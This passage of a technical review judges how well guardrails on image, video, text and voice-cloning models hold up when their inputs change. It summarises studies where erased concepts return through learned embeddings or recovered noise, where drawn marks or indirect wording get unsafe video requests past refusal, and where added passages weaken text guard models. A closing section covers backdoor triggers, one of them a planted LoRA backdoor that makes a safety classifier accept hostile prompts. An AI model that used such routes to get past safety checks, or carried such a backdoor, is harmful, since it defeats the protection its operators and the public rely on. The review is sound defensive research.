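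## Evidence from guardrails on images, learned inputs and text

Tests of other guardrails are often larger than PoseGuard's, and most count leaks or changed verdicts directly. How far their results apply to poses depends on what the testers changed.

A shifted skeleton is a small change to an input that the guardrail already covers. Many published tests instead send the forbidden content through a *new input route*, a kind of input that the developers didn't train the guardrail on or don't check. For PoseGuard, this could be a reference photo of a person already saluting, combined with a harmless skeleton. A leak there would reveal a gap in coverage but wouldn't show that the guardrail's recognition of skeletons is unstable. Several of the highest published failure rates come from new routes or from tests that mix the two effects.

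### Erased objects that come back

Weng and colleagues tested three methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. Receler trains small extra modules, using hostile prompts as part of the training. The researchers erased ten harmless classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, as stand-ins for restricted content.

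The researchers asked for the erased object in three ways. The simplest was a plain prompt that named it.

Another was a *learned embedding*. A text-to-image model turns each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Personalisation tools let users add a made-up word for something such as their own dog. The software adjusts only the new word's embedding, not the model's weights, until the model reproduces a reference picture. This took 1,500 steps in this benchmark. The researchers trained embeddings on an unedited copy of Stable Diffusion, then used them in prompts to the erased models.

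They also started the erased model from *recovered noise*. Image-editing tools often run a generator backwards, from a finished picture to the starting noise that would produce it. This noise looks like static but still carries information about the picture. The researchers recovered it with the unedited model.

The table shows the leak rates in percent. For comparison, the unedited model drew the object in 96.1% of images from plain prompts.

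| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, noisy reference pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Recovered noise, prompt naming the object | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Recovered noise, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The two rows for learned embeddings separate the effect of replacing the word with a learned embedding from the effect of a small change to the input. The replacement alone raised the leak rate by 14.7 percentage points for ESD and 17.2 for UCE. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures raised it by a further 32.8 points for ESD, more than twice the first increase, and by 18.5 points for UCE.

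The noise was random, with a limit of 8 per pixel (presumably out of 255 brightness levels), so it resembles accidental grain in a photo more than a pattern someone searched for to cause harm. The erased model receives an embedding that the software learned from the noisy picture, not the picture itself. The paper doesn't report how far the noise moved that embedding, and a small change in the picture could easily become a large change in the embedding over 1,500 adjustment steps.

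The nearest equivalent for poses is therefore a slightly grainy driving video. Pose-estimation software would still have to extract the skeleton from it, and the same amount of grain might move a wrist by one pixel or by fifty. The result is a good reason to test the whole chain, from video to skeleton to output, but it isn't evidence that a guardrail fails when the skeleton itself moves slightly. The test also used only one noise level, so it can't show whether leaks rise gradually or jump at some point.

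Receler's leak rate rose by only 2.7 points, from 12.4% to 15.1%. The rise came entirely from automobiles and ships, whose leak rates each rose by 14 points, while the other eight classes together leaked slightly less. Receler also resisted the adversarial prompts. Both results are probably due to its training on hostile prompts, which is also how Weng and colleagues explain the prompt results.

Low leak rates for learned embeddings still call for some caution, because the paper doesn't report how often the unedited model draws the object from the same embeddings. Some embeddings may fail on any model, which would make an erasure method look better than it is. This doesn't affect the high rates for ESD and UCE, since a leak proves that the embedding worked.

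The averages also hide large differences between objects. With ESD, noise on the reference pictures raised the leak rate for birds from 15.3% to 88.0%, but for deer only from 30.0% to 39.3%. With UCE, noise lowered the rate for ships from 70.0% to 59.3%. If gestures vary as much, a robustness result for one salute is weak evidence about a different gesture, so tests need to report each kind of gesture separately.

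### Nothing in the prompt to recognise

The effect of a new route is clearest with recovered noise, where the forbidden object appeared less often when the prompt named it than when the prompt was empty. Receler leaked in 28.0% of images when the prompt named the object and in 79.0% when it was empty. For UCE, the rate rose from 34.7% to 95.2%, which is about as often as the unedited model draws the object from a plain prompt.

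This makes sense if the erasure depends on the prompt. UCE changes how the model responds to certain words, which an empty prompt doesn't contain. The recovered noise already encodes the object, and the model completes the image. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. They propose a repair that overwrites the relevant part of the image during denoising.

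These leaks provide little evidence about small pose shifts, because slight changes to the guardrail's input didn't cause them. They do show that a guardrail that bases refusal on a particular input can be perfectly stable on that input and still fail. The equivalent test for PoseGuard would put the forbidden gesture in the photo or the starting noise and leave the skeleton harmless. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

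Access to the erased model made the new routes more effective. Embeddings learned on the erased model itself produced leak rates of 91.1% for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. With noise recovered on the erased model and an empty prompt, leak rates for all three exceeded 92%. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for published weights. Receler's training protected it well against hostile wording and transferred embeddings, but much less well against embeddings fitted to it, and hardly at all against recovered noise.

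In another comparison, again with an empty prompt, the researchers recovered the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of version 1.4. This mismatch resembles an accidental change more than an attack. The leak rate rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler, but fell from 95.2% to 78.1% for UCE. (The paper describes the rates as consistently higher with the mismatched version, which isn't true of UCE.) A pose test could include the same kind of change by extracting skeletons from one video with two different estimators.

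### Rewording the prompt

Rewording is a closer match to a pose shift because the request is still text and still asks for the same thing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OPSD-Erase* that their erasure method remains robust when prompts are reworded. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a newer model that uses a related technique called flow matching. These are the developers' own results, and their threat model excludes fine-tuning after release, but the results show that a guardrail inside the weights can survive a harmless change in the input.

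Zheng and colleagues' explanation of why older methods leak may also apply to PoseGuard. Most erasure methods train on half-denoised pictures from another source, such as the original model. During generation, the edited model's own half-denoised pictures drift away from those, so its training no longer covers them. Zheng and colleagues measured this drift and found that the error grew with it. Their method instead trains on the half-denoised pictures that the edited model produces.

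PoseGuard's safety term trains the model on noisy versions of a finished black frame. If generation from an unsafe skeleton drifts away from black, the model is then working from inputs that this training didn't cover. That could explain some of the distorted, partly suppressed frames in the PoseGuard paper. It could also make refusal more fragile for altered skeletons, since a slightly weaker response in the early steps might lead to a larger drift in the later ones. No published work appears to have tested either idea on a pose-guided model.

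### Harmless inputs that are harmful together

*SafeGen-Bench* contains 392 pairs of a starting frame and a text prompt, in ten categories of harm. The frames were meant to look harmless on their own.

Its example with a frame of hands beside a knife is the reverse of a perturbation test such as a pose shift, which changes the input but keeps its meaning. Here the frame stays identical, and the prompt makes it harmless or harmful. A filter that inspects only the frame would give the same verdict for both prompts, so it would score perfectly on stability but be wrong for one of them.

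The developers ran Llama Guard on the benchmark's prompts and LLaVAGuard on its starting frames. They report an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories. The filters did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often makes the harm explicit. They failed mostly because each filter inspected only half of the request.

The same benchmark also includes prompts translated into another language, a change closer to a perturbation because it should preserve their meaning. In the self-harm category, translation reduced the share of prompts that the text filter caught from 35% to 9%. The average unsafety score that GPT-4o gave to videos from Open-Sora-Plan hardly changed (36.4 before translation and 37.7 after), so the translated prompts kept their effect while getting past the filter more often. For CogVideoX, the score dropped from 70.8 to 32.0, probably because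 the model was worse at interpreting the translated prompts.

Testing only the filter would have shown the same number of failures for both generators, but many of the prompts that the filter missed no longer led to a harmful video with CogVideoX.

The benchmark's overall scores are weak evidence about today's products because all five generators date from 2024 or earlier. Average unsafety ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. These scores measure how harmful the videos looked on average, not how often a guardrail failed. Gen-3 Turbo also scored lowest for following the prompt, so some of its apparent safety may come from not doing what the user asked.

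### Instructions drawn on the picture

Newer image-to-video models can follow marks on the starting image, such as an arrow that shows where an object should move. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 452 unsafe requests that combine deliberately vague text with either such marks or a pair of before-and-after frames. The 64 requests that use pose lines or similar marks to show how a body should move are the most relevant to pose-guided generation.

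They tested four commercial models released between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported these attack success rates:

| Model | All 452 requests | 64 pose requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 79.7% |

These figures probably overstate the leak rate. An AI judge scored each video from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical harm), and a refused request scored 0. The average over all requests and models was 2.1, so at most 71% of requests could have scored 3 (a clear policy violation with moderate harm) or higher, even if all the rest scored 0. Since the average success rate was 88.9%, "success" must include some videos that the judge rated as safe or borderline safe. The simplest explanation is that it counts every request that the model didn't refuse.

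The gap is even larger for the pose requests. Their average score was 1.8, so at most 60% of them could have produced a video rated 3 or higher, but the reported success rate was 89.8%. The judge is also a weak point, because its scores for video harm had a correlation of only 0.55 with those of human experts, although it agreed with them much better on the text prompts (0.95).

The safer conclusion is that these models rarely refused unsafe requests given as marks on a picture. That is still a serious failure of input-conditioned refusal, and it shows that a pose can reach a generator as pixels in an image as well as through a skeleton file. But because this is a new route, a rate of 100% here doesn't mean that a guardrail trained on skeletons would fail after a small shift.

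Sun and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which only the wording changed. A language model rewrote each text prompt in two ways, one that openly named the harmful action and one that only hinted at it. Across five models, the attack success rate was 30.7% for direct wording and 50.0% for indirect wording. Kling's rate rose from 10.0% to 43.3%, and Wan's from 83.3% to 96.7%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 requests per wording for each model, so the results for individual models are rough.

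This rewriting is closer to a pose shift than the drawn marks are, because the route stays the same and the rewriter was told to keep the intent. But the change isn't neutral, because the indirect version removes the words a text filter would look for. A comparable pose test would alter the features the guardrail relies on most, which is a harder test than moving the whole figure. If every request that wasn't refused counts as a success, some of the additional successes may be mild videos produced by vaguer prompts.

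The benchmark has 45 safe requests that use the same kinds of marks, which are useful for measuring false refusals. The researchers report false refusals only for their own defence, which adds descriptions of similar known attacks to the user's prompt. With it, the four models refused between 8.9% and 15.6% of the safe requests, while the success rate for unsafe pose requests fell to between 43% and 63%. Without a figure for the undefended models, it isn't clear how many of the false refusals the defence caused.

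### Paraphrases and text guardrails

A paraphrase is probably the closest equivalent in text to a small pose shift. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models, which rate a chatbot's answer on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A language model paraphrased each answer and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. The researchers counted an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on a different side of 0.5 than the original.

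Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of confidently unsafe ratings flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of confidently safe ones. At face value this is alarming, because confident ratings are unstable almost only in the direction that lets harmful content through.

Several things probably exaggerate the contrast. Each figure is a worst case over a set of paraphrases, so it is higher than the chance that a single paraphrase flips the verdict. A set is also more likely to contain an invalid paraphrase than a single paraphrase is to be invalid. The model that checked the paraphrases reached a precision of just over 90% on a standard benchmark. If one in ten paraphrases had changed the meaning, about 65% of sets of ten would contain at least one that did ($1-0.9^{10}$).

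Selection may also matter. If most answers in the data are safe and scores depend partly on accidents of wording, the few answers with very low scores will include unusually many safe ones whose wording happened to lower their scores. A paraphrase then moves the score back towards its normal level, and the flip corrects a mistake. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, one guard model scored two polite refusals at 0.98 and 0.41. Figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% could also come from very small groups of answers. The result is good evidence that guard models react to surface wording, but weaker evidence about how often a truly harmful answer would get through.

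Larger changes in style had a clearer effect on safe answers. The researchers rewrote answers as legal jargon, pirate talk and other styles. Compared with ordinary paraphrases, these rewrites raised the share of confidently safe answers that flipped from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger version of Granite Guardian. Tests with ordinary paraphrases alone had suggested that wording almost never causes these models to reject safe answers. A pose test that used only small shifts could likewise underestimate false refusals.

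### Harmless material around a harmful request

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tests whether these added documents change a guardrail's verdict. The researchers ran 6,795 harmful questions through five guardrails (three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models), with and without five ordinary Wikipedia passages added to each question. They turned off random sampling, so the changes in verdict are unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

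The verdict flipped for 3% to 24% of the questions, depending on the guardrail, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of these flips were from correct to wrong, meaning the guardrail missed a harmful question it had previously caught. Llama Guard 4 flipped most often, on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of its flips were from correct to wrong. Overall, it missed about 19 more questions per hundred with the passages than without them.

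Guardrails that checked the chatbot's answers flipped their verdicts in 5% to 15% of cases, averaging 8.4%. People labelled a sample of 150 of these flips and judged 64% to be new mistakes. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards when checking answers, although it had been the least stable when checking questions. A model's robustness on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold on another.

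A single passage caused most of the effect, and using as many as ten made only a modest difference for most guardrails. Random passages also caused flips, so the text doesn't have to be related to the question. Longer reasoning reduced flips by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers in the one model where the researchers could measure it. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, new mistakes then made up a larger share of the flips on harmful questions.

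When the test used 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of the verdicts flipped. Only a third of these flips were new mistakes, and most removed a false refusal. So the passages moved verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the question was harmful. The guardrails seem to respond partly to the general character of the text, and adding a few encyclopedia paragraphs makes a request look more innocent.

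Five passages of at least 1,000 characters each are not a small change in length, and they leave the request untouched, whereas a pose shift alters the gesture's coordinates. A better comparison is a two-second salute in the middle of a long, ordinary dance. PoseGuard's only evidence on such mixed sequences is a set of pictures. To measure the effect, a tester could keep the salute fixed, add more and more ordinary frames before and after it, and record the leak rate for the frames that contain the salute. Harmless gestures that resemble the salute should be padded in the same way, because a guardrail that becomes more lenient with everything would otherwise appear to have improved on them.

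## Voice cloning: refusing to imitate a person from a changed sample

A voice-cloning model takes a text and a few seconds of someone's speech, and reads the text aloud in that person's voice. Researchers call such models *zero-shot* because they can do this for people who were not in their training data.

Suppose a woman asks the operator to stop anyone from cloning her voice. The operator has her podcast on file, but the next clip may come from a phone call in which she says different words, has a cold and is near traffic. Unlike a skeleton file, which can reach a guardrail twice unchanged, two recordings of a person always differ. Every new clip is therefore a natural perturbation, and a guardrail that blocks only the recordings on file won't protect her. The guardrail must also avoid blocking other people who sound like her.

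### What a similarity score means

Most tests of voice guardrails rely on a *speaker verifier*, a network that turns a clip into an embedding. Clips of the same person should give embeddings that point in similar directions. The score for two clips with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The highest possible score is 1, but the threshold for treating two clips as the same speaker depends on the verifier. The speech toolkit SpeechBrain uses a default threshold of 0.25 with the ECAPA-TDNN verifier. The example code for Microsoft's *wavlm-base-plus-sv* uses 0.86, with a comment that the best threshold depends on the data.

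Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, used a third verifier, WavLM-TDCNN, to score 200 pairs of real recordings. Excluding outliers, pairs from different speakers scored at most 0.32 and pairs from the same speaker scored at least 0.46. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean a clear match, a probable match or a clear mismatch, depending on the verifier.

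### Answering listed speakers in random voices

*Teacher-Guided Unlearning* (TGU), which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, resembles PoseGuard in that it trains the model to give a substitute output for certain inputs. The substitute here is speech in a random voice. VoiceBox, the model they used, can read a text without any voice sample, and the voice then depends on the random starting noise. During training, a frozen copy of the original model $\theta$ reads the text $y$ in such a voice. The guarded model $\theta^-$ learns to produce the same speech when it also receives a clip $x^f$ of a listed speaker:

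$$\theta^-(x^f,y)\approx\theta(y)$$

Most training examples come from other speakers and train the model in ordinary cloning. The method uses random voices because someone could reverse a fixed disguise, such as a constant change of pitch.

They listed ten speakers with about 20 minutes of audio each and kept back about five minutes per speaker for testing. The similarity between a listed speaker's sample and the output fell from 0.708 to 0.169. On this verifier, pairs of unrelated people average 0.09 and a quarter of them score above 0.17, so the outputs scored much like recordings of strangers. For allowed speakers, similarity fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Retraining the model from scratch without the ten speakers' recordings lowered their similarity only to 0.687, because a zero-shot model can clone people it was never trained on.

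A panel of 25 listeners agreed with the verifier. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the similarity of listed speakers' clones at 4.44 before the training and 1.28 after it. They rated real recordings of the same speakers at only 3.89, lower than the clones made before the training. The listeners were told to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the voice, and a clone tends to copy those conditions from its sample. Two real recordings of one person can therefore differ more than a recording and its clone, and a guardrail has to work despite the larger difference.

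This is better evidence of generalisation than PoseGuard's, because the test clips were new. But they came from the same collection of audiobook readings as the training clips, so a speaker's microphone and reading style probably changed little. Like PoseGuard's figures, 0.169 is also an average, so the model may still have imitated some clips well.

When requests to block speakers arrive one at a time, a later block can undo an earlier one. Kim, Kang and colleagues used TGU to block one speaker and then a second, without using the first speaker's recordings in the second round. The similarity between the model's output and the first speaker's voice rose from 0.164 back to 0.612. The second round trains the model to clone people in general, and nothing in it keeps the first speaker blocked.

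Their own method, CORTIS, limits each update to the weights that matter most for the new speaker. It also removes any part of the update $\delta$ that lies along directions $U$ used for earlier speakers:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

CORTIS kept similarity below 0.2 for all five speakers in a sequence, while similarity for allowed speakers fell from 0.649 to 0.527. An operator who tests a guardrail only once, before the next request arrives, would miss the kind of failure TGU showed. Each new test should include the test clips of every earlier speaker, but an operator who has deleted those recordings for privacy can't do this.

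### Subtracting an identity direction

*TruS*, from Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, needs no training. It works on F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model with a transformer inside, by altering the network's activations while it generates speech. The method first averages the activations for 30 other speakers to get a prototype $P$. If a listed speaker's clip produces the activation $X$, the identity direction $S$ and the altered activation $X'$ are

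$$S=\frac{X-P}{\lVert X-P\rVert},\qquad X'=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ would remove the whole component of $X$ along the identity direction. The method uses $\alpha=1.2$, which reverses the component's sign and leaves it at a fifth of its original size. To protect the words and the emotion, the method applies the change only at the layers and generation steps where the speaker differs most from the prototype.

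TruS needs a separate component to identify which speakers are on the list. In the experiments, the researchers turned the steering on for listed speakers and off for everyone else, so the scores for allowed speakers are those of the unguarded model. Lee and colleagues describe a pool of embeddings from people who have opted out, but they don't report how well a new clip can be matched to it. In a real service, if the matching missed a listed speaker's clip, the model would clone the voice without steering. TGU needs recordings of the listed person during training, but afterwards the network responds to new clips without a separate check.

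For ten listed speakers who were not in the model's training data, TruS lowered similarity from 0.668 to 0.488. This is hard to count as blocking, because 0.488 is almost twice SpeechBrain's default match threshold for ECAPA-TDNN, the type of verifier Lee and colleagues cite, though they don't name the exact version.

For speakers who were in the training data, TruS lowered the score of listed speakers from 0.657 to 0.477. A cruder method, which made nearly everyone sound like someone else, lowered it to 0.106, so TruS went about a third of the way to that level. This seems to be a weaker imitation rather than a refusal. Without a listening test, nobody knows whether a relative would still recognise the voice.

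In the same experiments, TGU reduced similarity only to 0.510 on F5-TTS after 430 hours of training. A competing team did this rerun, but it suggests that TGU's strong result on VoiceBox may not carry over to other models.

A further test used acted emotional speech. Similarity for listed speakers fell from 0.217 without the guardrail to 0.131 with it. The unguarded score was already below SpeechBrain's threshold, so the guarded score alone would overstate how well the guardrail blocked imitation. Either the unguarded model imitated these clips badly or the verifier could not match them.

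### Comparing the clip with a list

An input filter compares each new clip with stored embeddings of listed speakers and blocks or replaces the clip if the similarity is too high. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested such a filter on StyleTTS2, an open speech model. If a clip's similarity to any recording of a listed speaker was above 0.86, the filter replaced the clip with one from an allowed speaker.

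When only one speaker was listed, the filter also replaced the voices of allowed speakers. The similarity between their output and their own samples fell from 0.87 to 0.63. When the researchers gave a second filter the listed speaker's identity, allowed speakers stayed at 0.87 and the listed speaker scored 0.63. Since a substitute voice scores 0.63, the first filter must have replaced nearly every clip.

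The threshold is the likely reason. With this verifier, even unrelated voices score about 0.7 on average against a listed speaker, so 0.86 is not far above that average. The filter also needs only one match among the listed speaker's recordings. If each comparison had a 3% chance of a false match, and the comparisons were independent, 100 recordings would give at least one false match 95% of the time ($1-0.97^{100}$). Recordings of one person are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but more recordings would still make a false match more likely.

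Lertpetchpun and colleagues rightly conclude that simple filtering with the default threshold is insufficient. They did not test a filter with a threshold chosen on suitable recordings, so their results provide little evidence about whether one would be sufficient.

### Separation as the list grows

The same study trained refusal into StyleTTS2. Given a listed speaker's clip, the model learns to produce the style of a randomly chosen allowed speaker. The strongest version adds a *triplet loss*, which pushes the output's representation $z$ towards that target and away from a listed speaker:

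$$\big[\lVert z-z_{\text{target}}\rVert^2-\lVert z-z_{\text{listed}}\rVert^2+0.3\big]_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the push stops once $z$ is closer to the target by a margin of 0.3.

The researchers measured the result with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a random output made from an allowed speaker's sample is more similar to that sample than a random output made from a listed speaker's sample is to its own, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means complete separation between the two groups, and 0.5 means the guardrail treats them alike.

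| Guardrail | 1 listed speaker | 15 listed | 100 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Filter with threshold 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Filter told who is listed | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Trained refusal | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Trained refusal with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The listed speaker's output is the closer imitation in one pair out of 20 at 0.95, and in more than a third of pairs at 0.64.

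The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the leak rate. If every listed speaker scored 0.80 and every allowed speaker 0.85, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the model might still be imitating everyone.

With one listed speaker, trained refusal surprisingly beat the perfectly informed filter, probably because the speech was damaged. The listed speaker's outputs had a similarity of 0.48, well below the 0.63 of a natural substitute voice. The share of wrongly transcribed words rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and an automatic naturalness score fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Garbled speech can still be a refusal, but the separation it produces makes the model look better at switching to another voice than it is.

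### Crowding among voices

The informed filter's AUC stays at 0.91 with 100 speakers, so the metric itself does not explain the decline. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. Each listed voice occupies a region of the embedding space wide enough to include how that person sounds over the phone or with a cold. With one listed speaker, the model can move the output almost anywhere else, but with 100, the regions overlap with one another and with those of allowed speakers. Moving the output away from one listed voice may then bring it closer to another. Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) also attribute the decline to overlapping identities in an earlier version of the study, *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*.

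Crowding also affects filters. If a well-tuned filter had a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching an allowed clip to each listed speaker, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly block 0.1% of allowed clips with one speaker on the list and 9.5% with 100. Requiring a closer match would reduce these false refusals, but the filter would miss more of the listed speakers' unusual recordings.

Too little training per speaker may account for part of the decline, however. The researchers report the same 60,000 training steps throughout, so each of 100 speakers would have received about a hundredth of the training that a single speaker did. TGU showed no such decline on VoiceBox between one listed speaker (0.164) and ten (0.169), though ten is a short list. PoseGuard's LoRA version also lost quality as its list of poses grew, so the difficulty may not be specific to voices. Training on 100 speakers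 for much longer would help to separate the two explanations.

The study's worst-case score, *Max-FSSIM*, asks whether an output resembles somebody else on the list. For each output $u$ made from listed speaker $i$'s sample, it takes the highest similarity to the average embedding $\bar e_s$ of any other listed speaker, then averages over all outputs:

$$\text{Max-FSSIM}=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{s\neq i}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u),\bar e_s\big)\Big]$$

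Here $\phi(u)$ is the output's embedding. The trained methods scored 0.91 with 15 listed speakers and 0.91 to 0.95 with 100. Because these values exceed 0.86, the researchers describe worst-case identity leakage as unresolved.

That reading is doubtful. The informed filter never passes a listed speaker's sample to the model, yet it scores 0.91 and 0.94, the same as the unguarded model. With this verifier, almost any voice apparently has a close neighbour in a group of 15, so the high scores are evidence of crowding rather than of a leak. The score would be more useful if it were reported with the informed filter's value as a baseline, and if a few listeners judged whether the closest pairs sound alike.

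### Noise, compression, pitch and sound-alikes

None of these studies tested whether the guardrail still refuses to imitate a listed person when the clip has added noise, compression or a changed pitch, and no other published work appears to have done so. The TGU paper's experiment with loud noise measures whether the guarded model can still repair damaged recordings of allowed speakers. Kim, Kang and colleagues state that they did not study attempts to recover a blocked voice.

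Only one test directly examines sound-alikes, and it covers only false refusals. Kim and colleagues selected clips of allowed speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to at least one clip of a listed speaker. TGU imitated these allowed speakers almost as well as the unguarded model did (0.622 against 0.637). This is encouraging, because a guardrail that blocked everyone who sounds like a listed speaker would have scored far lower. But the selection used the best match among many clips, and a single high score may come from a chance feature of the recording, so some of the selected speakers may not sound much like a listed person. A harder test would use siblings or professional impersonators.

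Tests of the verifiers that filters depend on provide indirect evidence about the filters. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where a verifier rejects the same share of true matches as it accepts of false ones. Averaged over 12 systems, the rate was 8.3% when both clips were neutral speech and 25.6% when a neutral clip was compared with a fearful one. At that threshold, a filter would miss about a quarter of a listed person's fearful clips and wrongly match about a quarter of clips from other people.

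Five of the 12 systems were not trained to tell speakers apart, so a good filter should do better than this average. Kamel and colleagues warn that they could not verify the exact model versions and clip pairings behind all of the results.

In their data on the seven systems trained on speakers, emotion and noise together raised the error by an average of about the sum of the two separate effects. In individual settings, the combined error was up to 13.9 percentage points higher than that sum predicts. A voice test therefore needs some realistic combinations, such as an upset caller on a noisy line, as well as single changes.

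*ReDimNet2+* (2026) tests a speaker verifier with a method that would also suit voice guardrails. It degrades the same clips in 26 ways, using different channel effects and compression methods, and repeats the same comparisons on every version. The paper pools the results into one error rate, but a guardrail test should report a separate rate for each version, to show whether the failures come from telephone compression or something else.

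The tester should also compare both the guarded and the unguarded output with untouched recordings of the listed person. Most of the studies above instead compare the output with the clip that the user submitted. If the tester has raised the pitch of that clip, a faithful clone will match it and may no longer sound like the listed person. A changed clip is a valid test case only if the unguarded clone still sounds like that person.

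## Why recognising the input has limits

A guardrail trained on a list of restricted examples can refuse other inputs only if they share the features it learned from that list. Those features might be the shape of an arm, its place in the frame or just the height of a wrist.

### How far a trained trigger reaches

People who study backdoor attacks have measured this for years, because a trigger that fails when the camera moves is of little use to an attacker.

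Early results suggested that triggers were very fragile. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to give a wrong label whenever a 3-by-3-pixel square appeared in the bottom right corner of a small photo. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to below 50%, and mirroring the photo cut it to about 1%. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which should tolerate shifts. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, also found that such networks sometimes learn a trigger's absolute position. PoseGuard's pose encoder is convolutional too, so it probably tolerates shifts, but this isn't guaranteed.

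Darkening the square weakened the trigger sharply, but brightening it did not, so the network had apparently learned to respond to any square at least as bright as the original. A pose guardrail could learn a similar rule and block an arm raised higher than in the training example while missing one raised slightly lower. A tester should therefore bend each joint in both directions.

More varied training data largely solved the problem. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored, shrank and moved the training pictures, two of their three attacks worked at least 98.7% of the time on pictures changed in the same ways.

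Recent triggers tolerate much more variation. Many of the newer tests use vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *BadVLA* (2025), the trigger's position made almost no difference. In *BEAT* (2025), a vase set off the backdoor in some cases when only part of it was visible. The trigger in *FlowHijack* (2026) worked more than 95% of the time at sizes from half to twice the original. One trigger in that study was an upside-down cup, and the model learned to react to the cup being upside down rather than to the cup itself. A pose guardrail likewise needs to tolerate changes in size and position while remaining sensitive to the detail that gives the pose its meaning.

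A trigger's effect can also extend to similar inputs. *FlipVLA* (2026) used a red mug as a trigger, and the robot failed at least 90% of its attempts in all eight positions tested. But with an orange mug in view, the robot succeeded in only 65% to 83% of attempts, possibly because orange is close to red. In a guardrail, such failures would be false refusals. These attackers designed their triggers for the physical world, so the results show what training can achieve, but not whether PoseGuard's training achieved it.

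It is hard to predict which feature a network will learn. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small language model to separate hostile prompts from harmless ones, and planted a backdoor that made the model accept a hostile prompt if it began by citing one particular RFC (a numbered document that defines an internet standard). The table shows how often different citations triggered the backdoor.

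| Citation at the start of the prompt | 20 planted examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact citation from training | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs in the same format | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Other organisations' standards in a similar format | 4% | 20% | 17% |

The model mostly learned the letters "RFC", although Lelle had expected it to learn the general format of a citation. With the same trigger, a model from another family learned the word "per" instead. Openings that began with "per" then set off its backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other openings.

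The same thing could happen with poses. A model trained to refuse a salute might learn to refuse any raised right wrist. It would pass every test with small shifts and rotations, but it would also refuse harmless poses, such as hailing a taxi. PoseGuard's limb-angle test is too small and informal to rule this out.

Other studies differ on how much a text trigger can change and still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked, wherever they appeared in the prompt. In an example from *PEPPER* (2025), an image generator with a backdoor triggered by "beautiful cat" still produced the attacker's chosen image, a zebra, when the prompt said "pretty neko". But in *Trigger without Trace* (2025), three attacks on image generators worked only 0%, 28% and 35% of the time after a defence replaced letters and words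 in the prompt. That defence also badly damaged the images from ordinary prompts, so the rewording was hardly a small change.

Tests with near misses can show what a model has learned. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is the idea of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however it is worded. The researchers left out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard to see whether a partial match was enough to activate the backdoor. A similar test for a salute could keep the raised arm but close the hand, or keep the hand open but lower the arm.

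More training data can probably remove most of this limit. Varied copies of the restricted poses would make the guardrail respond to more versions of them, and harmless poses that look similar would help it respond to the right feature.

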